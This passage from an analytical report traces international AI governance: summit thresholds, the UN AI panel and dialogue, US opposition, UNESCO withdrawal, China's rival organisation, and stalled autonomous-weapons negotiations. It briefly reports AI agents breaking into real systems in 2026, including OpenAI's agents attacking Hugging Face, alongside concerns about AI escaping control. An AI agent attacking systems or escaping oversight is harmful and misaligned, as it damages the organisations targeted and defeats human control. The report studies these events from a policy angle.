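Governments kept the easier promises. They have continued to meet about once a year. They also promised to support an independent scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said the next edition was due in time for the Paris summit, and it came out in January 2025. In Seoul, ministers planned to share good practice and work together on testing guidelines, and the network published its first such document in 2026.

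The governments did not keep the promise on thresholds. Their ministers had planned only to identify thresholds, with the "ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported at the time that 27 nations and the EU would set "red lines" for AI. A threshold would have marked the level of ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, at which a model without safeguards becomes a severe risk. Governments could then have agreed what to do about a model that crossed it.

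Preparations for Paris took a different direction. A working group of 29 states, with international organisations, companies and campaign groups, met for seven months. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group looked for points of consensus and mapped what AI governance needed, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, with safety frameworks as one item among many. Any thresholds that governments may have drafted in private did not reach the Paris or New Delhi texts.

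The American change of government cannot explain all of this. Most of the seven months fell before Trump took office, and the countries that signed in Paris, including France, Germany and India, also dropped the subject. RUSI's commentary describes safety researchers as disappointed because they had expected the new hosts to respect what Bletchley had started, even if priorities shifted. The deadline passed without any government announcing that it was abandoning the work. This is a collective case of staying but doing less, a year before the 2026 markers.

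Companies had already taken on part of the task. In Seoul, 16 developers from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed separate commitments to take advice from governments when setting thresholds, according to the UK government. In July 2025 Clark told Parliament that Britain expected all of them to honour their commitments, and that the AI Security Institute was discussing the details with the main developers. Each company still decides its own thresholds. A common threshold would also have needed agreed testing methods, which governments lacked at the time of the network's pilot.

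### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are to use AI to spread prosperity and to ensure that people use it in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way, so safety is again on the official agenda. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, will shape the programme as the government's delegate. Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can take part in preparatory meetings.

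The main event of the 2027 Geneva AI summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It will take place back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Albert Rosti, the Swiss minister who presented the plans in July, wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

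Geneva will be the first of these summits since AI agents broke into real systems in the summer of 2026. Switzerland's Federal Council approved its plans for the summit on 12 August, less than four weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The council wants partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the summit, but the August plans did not include a text for governments to sign. The Swiss say the framework is open enough to include new developments, so governments could still return to the thresholds.

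## The UN's AI panel and dialogue

The Paris statement, signed by 58 countries, repeated a promise to start a dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations. UN members had promised the dialogue, along with an international scientific panel on AI, in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, both ideas came from an advisory body of experts, which wanted a panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy meeting that would draw on the panel's work.

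Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details. By 17 July 2025, governments were on the fourth revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). On 26 August, the General Assembly adopted the final version without a vote, 11 months after the Compact.

### What the two bodies can do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from any one country.

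The panel publishes one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. It works from existing research, and its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no right to test models or see companies' data.

The dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary in their own names, so governments have nothing to sign. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities.

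Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. UN staff support them within existing budgets, and donors can add voluntary contributions. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue both when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

Under Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's account of exit, governments would have little reason to resent the panel or the dialogue, since neither can outvote or police them. States also have no separate membership to give up. Short of leaving the UN, a government that dislikes either body can only object, stay away or send junior officials.

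### The vote on the panel's members

Before 2026, the Assembly had adopted its main texts on civilian AI without a vote:

| Date | Text | Result | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | – |
| 1 July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | No vote | – |
| 22 September 2024 | Pact for the Future, including the Compact | No vote | – |
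| 26 August 2025 | Creation of the panel and dialogue | No vote | – |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Paraguay, United States |

The Assembly votes separately on autonomous weapons. In 2024, Russia objected on sovereignty grounds and tried to add a clause to the Pact that would keep the UN out of countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly set the amendment aside by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

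In February 2026 the United States objected and asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the US complaint that the panel and dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP (2026) quotes her as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". She feared that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, and she called the UN's selection of members "non-transparent".

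The secretary-general, António Guterres, said the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom two UN agencies and the UN's technology office had reviewed independently. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Spain's delegate argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone.

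Some supporters had reservations too. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member who it said had ties to a state-owned bank. Britain voted for the list but urged the panel to publish rules on how it would use evidence and settle disagreements. Such rules would partly address the American complaint about transparency.

Only Paraguay voted with the United States against the panel, though 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, although Israel had announced only weeks earlier that it was cutting ties with several other UN bodies. Argentina, which had followed the United States out of the WHO, did not vote against the panel.

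Two American university professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members of the panel despite the American vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed without a vote another American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's inspection unit.

### Why the United States objected

The United States hardened its position before the 2026 risk markers. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States stayed away from the dialogue's launch the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, it called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

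This was a change even from Trump's first term. CSIS notes that the United States endorsed international principles on AI in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, in 2020. AI became much more powerful between Trump's two terms, so the change at first appears to support the nationalist retrenchment hypothesis.

But the administration opposes global rules because it thinks they would slow American companies and give China influence, and it would rather set standards by selling American technology abroad. In 2025 Kratsios dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation". Leaving cooperation because a government thinks the danger is exaggerated is nearly the opposite of what the hypothesis describes.

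The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the two bodies could become. The panel cannot prescribe anything today, but under the resolution, the second dialogue is already meant to produce more than the first. If governments later use the dialogue's common understandings to negotiate rules, a state that had accepted each small step would find it harder to object.

### The panel's first report and the Geneva meeting

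The panel published a preliminary report at the start of July 2026, after three months of work. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's main argument is that governments need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also noted that AI is concentrated, with the United States holding about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent.

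The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The first dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, although the meeting is commonly described as one of all 193 members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers.

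The United States, which had refused to attend the launch and had voted against the panel, took part this time, but at a low level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Other large powers did not always send ministers either, so her rank is less significant than it might seem. China's ambassador in Geneva spoke about the gap between rich and poor countries' access to AI, and a senior European Commission official delivered the EU's statement. The United Arab Emirates sent its minister for AI.

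In the 1,500 written submissions sent before the dialogue, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

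- AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide who benefits, so countries need investment and cooperation.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

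None of the four deals specifically with severe risks, such as AI that escapes control. As with the summit declarations, governments found it easier to agree on development than on risks. The summary covers a meeting that ended four days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't include governments' reactions to the attack.

The panel reacted faster, assessing the attack within about two months even though it depends on published research. When the Assembly's new session opened in September, the panel published a brief on AI agents that described the attack in detail. It had apparently added this subject, since the planned briefs that Tanner and colleagues listed in August were on the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work.

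### The Security Council in September 2026

France, which held the Security Council's presidency, called a meeting on advanced AI for 23 September. The Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the September meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

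The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke to the Security Council. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common standards for testing models and narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for stronger standards for disclosing incidents. He said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions.

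Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio went further and called for governments to license the most advanced AI. The ban on prescriptions covers the panel's annual report and does not stop members from giving their opinions. But having a co-chair who campaigns for licensing may make it harder to convince the American government that the panel only assesses evidence.

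The governments largely kept to their earlier positions. France wanted an international framework, and Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

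Kratsios told the Council that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted countries to share good practice and build their own expertise. Trump had told the Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

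This was ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare incident of June. The American position barely moved towards either the retreat the hypothesis predicts or the cooperation Wilkinson and colleagues expect. Interest grew elsewhere, and 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. But speeches commit states to little, and France had called the Council meeting as a briefing, with no proposed agreement for members to accept or reject.

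### The American exit from UNESCO

The United States is about to leave UNESCO, one of the two UN agencies that reviewed the candidates for the panel. The Trump administration announced its decision in July 2025. Under UNESCO's constitution, an exit takes effect on 31 December of the year after a member gives notice, so American membership ends on 31 December 2026. Trump's order of February 2025, which led to the list of 66 bodies, had asked for a separate, quicker review of UNESCO.

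| Announced | Left | Main complaints | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1983 | End of 1984 | Politicisation, hostility to a free press, rising budget | October 2003 |
| October 2017 | End of 2018 | Bias against Israel, unpaid American dues, need for reform | July 2023 |
| July 2025 | Due at the end of 2026 | "Divisive" social causes, UN development goals, Palestinian membership | – |

The complaints have little to do with AI. Concern about AI helped bring the United States back to UNESCO in 2023, when American officials argued that their absence was letting China shape the organization's standards on AI and technology education. A change of president led the government to withdraw again.

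Other states have followed the United States out of UNESCO more readily than out of most bodies. Britain and Singapore left a year after the first American exit and returned in 1997 and 2007 respectively. Israel left alongside the United States in 2018. Nicaragua announced its departure in May 2025, but it was not copying the United States, which announced its own latest exit two months later. Nicaragua was leaving over a press freedom prize that UNESCO had given to a Nicaraguan newspaper.

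UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It asks governments to assess the effects of AI systems on people, keep humans responsible for decisions, and avoid using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time, so it did not take part in the adoption.

The recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO members must bring it to the attention of their national authorities and report on what they have done about it. After its exit, the United States will no longer have these duties or a vote on revisions to the text. The recommendation will still apply to the remaining members. UNESCO will also lose American dues, which made up about 8 per cent of its total budget in 2025, and that could leave less money to help poorer countries apply the recommendation.

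This is the strongest such case at the UN because it is a formal exit from an organisation with a role in AI. But it came a year before the summer's incidents, for unrelated reasons, and under a president who had already withdrawn from the same organisation once.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has supported the UN's work while building its own organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to found it in Shanghai a year later. DWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?* names seven of the reported participants, none of them in the G7: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal and South Africa. However, the article is a weak source for a membership list.

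Signing an agreement does not put an organisation into operation, and Tanner and colleagues still described this one as proposed in August 2026. Once it is running, it should count as a formal intergovernmental organisation, unlike the panel, the dialogue or the testing network.

The new organisation is separate from the UN, but China's action plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the main place for governing AI, and China voted for the panel. Tanner and colleagues nevertheless think China is trying to build alternative institutions. CSIS thinks China also supports the UN in order to weaken American leadership. China has reason to want both the UN and the new organisation, because it gains from the UN's universal membership and can set more of the agenda in Shanghai.

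The new organisation may also appeal to governments because they put help with capacity first in the UN consultations, and the UN has little money to provide it. China has promised thousands of training places for people from developing countries, and its open models are relatively cheap to use.

The United States has been gathering partners too. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 members in Pax Silica after its June 2026 summit, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, although only ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration that November. Neither power has given up its UN seat to build its own group.

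### Consensus, speed and money

Some observers blame the UN's weakness on AI mainly on the way it works. Chatham House lists its lack of enforcement powers, its slowness, spending cuts and a search for consensus that can reduce agreements to what every state will accept. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

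The Assembly prefers consensus but can decide by majority, as it did when it appointed the panel, so no single government can block it the way Russia can block the Wassenaar Arrangement. Consensus still shaped what the two bodies may do. In August 2025, before the United States had openly rejected the project, governments accepted the ban on military subjects, the non-prescriptive reports and the lack of new funding. American negotiators may have wanted some of these limits, but many developing countries also stressed national sovereignty, and CSIS notes that states generally preferred to discuss military AI elsewhere.

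The UN's slow pace is a serious problem. The panel's first report came out 21 months after governments promised to create the panel. At the rates the panel gave, the length of tasks that agents could handle would have grown about 8-fold in that time if it doubled every seven months, and almost 40-fold if it doubled every four. Most of the delay came before the panel had any members. Once it existed, it produced a report in three months and its brief on agents soon afterwards, which suggests that setting up a UN body takes longer than producing a report.

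The UN's spending cuts partly reflect late or missing payments from the United States, the largest contributor to its regular budget. A large contributor that stays but pays less can weaken the organisation more than a small state that leaves.

American opposition is also an obstacle, and better UN procedures would not remove it. Most of the leading developers and most of the computing power are in the United States, so a UN rule on advanced AI would do little without American cooperation. The UN's procedures explain why the panel and dialogue began with modest powers, and American opposition makes it unlikely that they will soon gain stronger ones.

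Governments will try again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have until then to find common understandings that governments will accept. The United States can refuse to join any such understandings, but it would need many more votes than it had in February 2026 to stop the Assembly from renewing the dialogue.

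## Military AI and autonomous weapons

The UN's panel and dialogue are not allowed to cover military AI, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. Governments instead discuss military uses at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which produce non-binding texts, and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have talked for more than ten years about weapons that choose their own targets.

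### The military AI summits

The Netherlands hosted the first summit, South Korea the second and Spain the third. Support fell sharply at the third:

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Principles on responsible use | 35 of more than 80 present | No | No |

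China accepted a general text and then did not join a more specific one, much as it had at the civilian AI summits. The American refusal to endorse the A Coruña text is stronger evidence of retreat because that text, unlike the Paris statement, covered the same subject as two texts that the United States had already endorsed.

The principles were mild. According to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which draws on Reuters, they would keep humans accountable for AI-driven weapons, ensure clear command structures and encourage openness about oversight where possible. Later the same month, both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which covers civilian AI and is even vaguer. They were therefore still willing to sign AI declarations, and their objection was to this subject or this text.

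Officials at A Coruña described a dilemma in which a country that limits its own use of military AI may fall behind rivals that accept fewer limits. In an example with invented scores, two rival armies each decide whether a person must approve every strike. If both require it, each scores 3. If neither does, each scores 1, because their weapons are faster but accidents and escalation are more likely. If only one requires it, that side scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Whatever the other side does, each army does better without the limit (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both drop it and each scores 1.

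Rivals that face each other year after year can escape this trap, because each can punish cheating by dropping its own limit. Suppose each side values next year's result at a fraction δ of this year's. If it takes *k* years to notice that the other side has cheated, each side does better by keeping the limit only when δ<sup>*k*</sup> is at least one third. That requires a δ of at least 0.33 if cheating is discovered after one year and about 0.8 if it is discovered after five, so slower detection means both governments must give more weight to the future. Cheating on limits for autonomous weapons is hard to detect because the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may be its software.

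This reasoning explains resistance to a ban better than it explains the refusals to sign at A Coruña. The declaration prohibited no weapon and had no legal force, so signing it could not have left a country with the score of 0. France, Germany and Britain signed it, as did Ukraine, which has more to lose from self-restraint than almost any other state because it is fighting a rival that uses such weapons. The governments that refused may have worried more about what the principles would lead to, which would fit Yasmin Afina's remark that the text was more concrete than earlier ones.

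Gamereactor also reports that strained relations between Washington and its European allies made many governments hesitant to commit. This is some evidence that American conduct affected other countries' decisions, as the prediction about spread requires. But it is unclear how many more would have signed if the United States had, and the hesitation came from a diplomatic quarrel, not from the growing power of military AI.

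The American position had changed before A Coruña. The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two summits, had proposed a resolution on military AI in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes all member states. The United States voted for such a resolution in 2024 but against the 2025 version, which the committee adopted by 163 votes to 5. That resolution would only set up a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes the American explanation that settling the future of AI at the UN "would be a gross violation of national sovereignty". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the vote with Trump's call for the United States to win a "race" in AI.

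This is close to the fear of losing control behind the nationalist retrenchment hypothesis. But the United States was protecting a lead, and it did not mention any danger from other countries' AI when it explained its vote. The vote also came in the autumn of 2025, before the 2026 risk markers.

### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework with five protocols on particular weapons, including mines, booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include Russia, China, the United States and Israel, none of which joined the Ottawa Convention on landmines. Rules agreed under it could therefore apply to the states that build the most advanced weapons.

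The talks concern autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2024) defines as systems that select targets and apply force based on sensor data instead of human input. An expert group has examined them since 2016. Many governments favour a two-tier approach that would ban some of these weapons and limit the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, wants to ban those with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly.

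As in the Wassenaar Arrangement, decisions need consensus, and the parties cannot settle disagreements by majority vote. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". A state willing to hold out can then demand almost anything in return for its agreement.

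The need for consensus has not always prevented new rules. In 1995 the parties agreed to restrict blinding lasers, which armies had hardly begun to use, so no large power gave up much. Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict because several powers already have them or are close to having them.

The expert group finished its work in September 2026 with a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

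### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked governments to start negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026, and the conference was the last realistic chance to meet that date. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

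Russia obstructed the proceedings before anyone could discuss the proposal. On the Thursday and Friday before the conference, two annual meetings on the convention's existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to the agendas only if observers, such as the EU and campaign groups, spoke in a single session at the end of the day and avoided politics. It also insisted that the whole session stop if any party complained of a breach. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

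Ireland said the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over observers' statements, and the United States and Britain also objected. On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda in the same way, and the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, had to move the discussions behind closed doors. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that campaigners saw this as an attempt to avoid criticism of Russia's alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

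The substantive talks did begin, and the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol had the support of a clear majority. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows how the wording changed over the last days:

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
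| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning the majority had given up its most important point by accepting the word "instrument", which may or may not mean something binding. Russia reportedly still rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the majority dropped those too. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations.

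Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. However, RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called restrictions "premature".

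The United States wanted a non-binding instrument and proposed a five-year process. Its delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but it would not support a binding treaty. Israel also opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Israel was much less prominent than Russia in accounts of the final night.

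Several other governments were content with a weak result. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the same Guardian report. The EU backed an "ambitious" mandate but left its legal form open. Under a consensus rule, such governments can let Russia take the blame for an outcome they accept, and it is unclear how firmly they would have supported a binding protocol if Russia had given way. More than 100 states wanted new law, but they did not include most of the countries with the strongest arms industries.

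### What the parties left undecided

The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. One option is a sixth protocol, which would bind the states that accepted it. The parties have not decided whether the instrument will prohibit anything, whether any of it will be binding, or how much human control it will require. Any party can block the group's recommendation or the text. Autonomous weapons are on the provisional agenda for a meeting of the parties in 2028.

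Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. According to Anews, Thöni was pleased that the parties had agreed to start work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. Their positive view has some basis, since the previous mandate covered only the elements of a possible instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and has an end date.

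A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on Russia's proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in December 2024. The important difference is that the autonomous weapons mandate names only an instrument as the goal, not a convention.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said states had decided it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

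The case for calling it a failure is stronger. The parties gained a deadline for their experts, but the states that oppose binding rules conceded nothing, and any of them can do in 2028 what Russia did in November. The optimistic reading is right only if at least Russia and the United States change their minds within two years, and neither gave any sign of doing so in Geneva.

### Votes at the United Nations

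No single state can block a General Assembly resolution, so votes there show what governments support. The First Committee votes each autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and the full Assembly usually votes on it about a month later. The counts below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
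| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia (committee) |
| 2024 | Open consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (Assembly) |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163–5–9 | Not yet held in late November | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

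The number of states supporting the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons has not grown. Human Rights Watch called the 166 votes in December 2024 a record. That was true for the full Assembly, but the resolution had received fewer votes in committee that autumn than the year before. Many of these differences are due to attendance. Each year, between 91 and 93 per cent of the states voting in committee were in favour.

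The resolutions states voted for became more ambitious, from asking the secretary-general to collect opinions in 2023 to calling for negotiations in 2026. Campaigners warn against reading too much into the earlier majorities. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots complains that a few heavily armed states had insisted on a narrower text before the vote. The following year's resolution dropped the New York consultations, which 96 states had attended in May 2025, and only encouraged "further exchanges". The 2026 result is more impressive because almost as many governments supported a stronger request.

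Support for negotiating inside the convention also appears to have grown. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to begin negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). About 100 supported negotiating in November 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because signing a joint statement takes more initiative than supporting an existing proposal.

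Only Russia and Belarus voted against the resolution in all four years. India voted against it in 2023 but has since stopped doing so, as have Mali and Niger. Israel and North Korea abstained in 2023 and later voted against it. The most important change is in the United States' position. It voted for the first resolution, though it opposed any process that would compete with the convention's expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. By December 2025 it was voting against, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows.

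Russia's reasons, by contrast, have barely changed. In 2023 its delegate said that existing law already covered these weapons, that they could be more accurate than a human operator, and that Russia opposed both a moratorium and a binding instrument. He called the convention's expert group the only suitable forum. The next year, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) again called the resolution's goal unacceptable. Russia has told the General Assembly to leave the subject to the convention, but it has also refused to allow negotiations there.

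China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". According to the Guardian, China was among the states in Geneva that said they supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. China could safely say so as long as Russia was certain to refuse.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain and France joined Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States in voting against this narrower text. Some governments that support cooperation on AI elsewhere therefore also oppose UN texts on military AI, and their position has more to do with their own weapons than with nationalism.

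### Why no state left the convention

The convention had 128 parties both when the expert group finished in September and when the review conference ended. No government is known to have given notice of withdrawal over autonomous weapons, despite deadlock, all-night sessions and open accusations of bad faith.

Meanwhile, the danger had grown. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) links the calls for a treaty to the increasing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. Accounts differ on how far their use has spread. Campaigners told AP that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widespread. A Brazilian delegate said in Geneva that autonomous weapons were no longer weapons of the future. In Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous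 weapons* (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says that progress in AI has given the need for rules "new urgency".

Most governments responded to the growing danger by asking for more rules, as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect. The states that resisted were mainly those with the technology. As the weapons become more capable, they become more useful to own, so their owners would lose more under a ban. This is a rise in *c* in the earlier invented example. Similar pressure led five states bordering Russia to leave the Ottawa Convention, which already bound them. No ban on autonomous weapons existed yet, so opponents only had to prevent one.

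Blocking had fewer drawbacks for Russia than leaving. If Russia had left, it would have lost its veto, and the remaining parties could then have tried to agree a protocol without it. It would also have gained little legal freedom, because under Article 9 of the convention a withdrawal takes effect after a year, and a state that is at war by then remains bound until the fighting ends. Leaving is also public, and Schmidt found that other parties later ratify fewer agreements with a state that withdraws first. By blocking, Russia kept its seat, broke no obligation and did much of the blocking in private. The UN's draft report on the conference did not name the country responsible for the deadlock.

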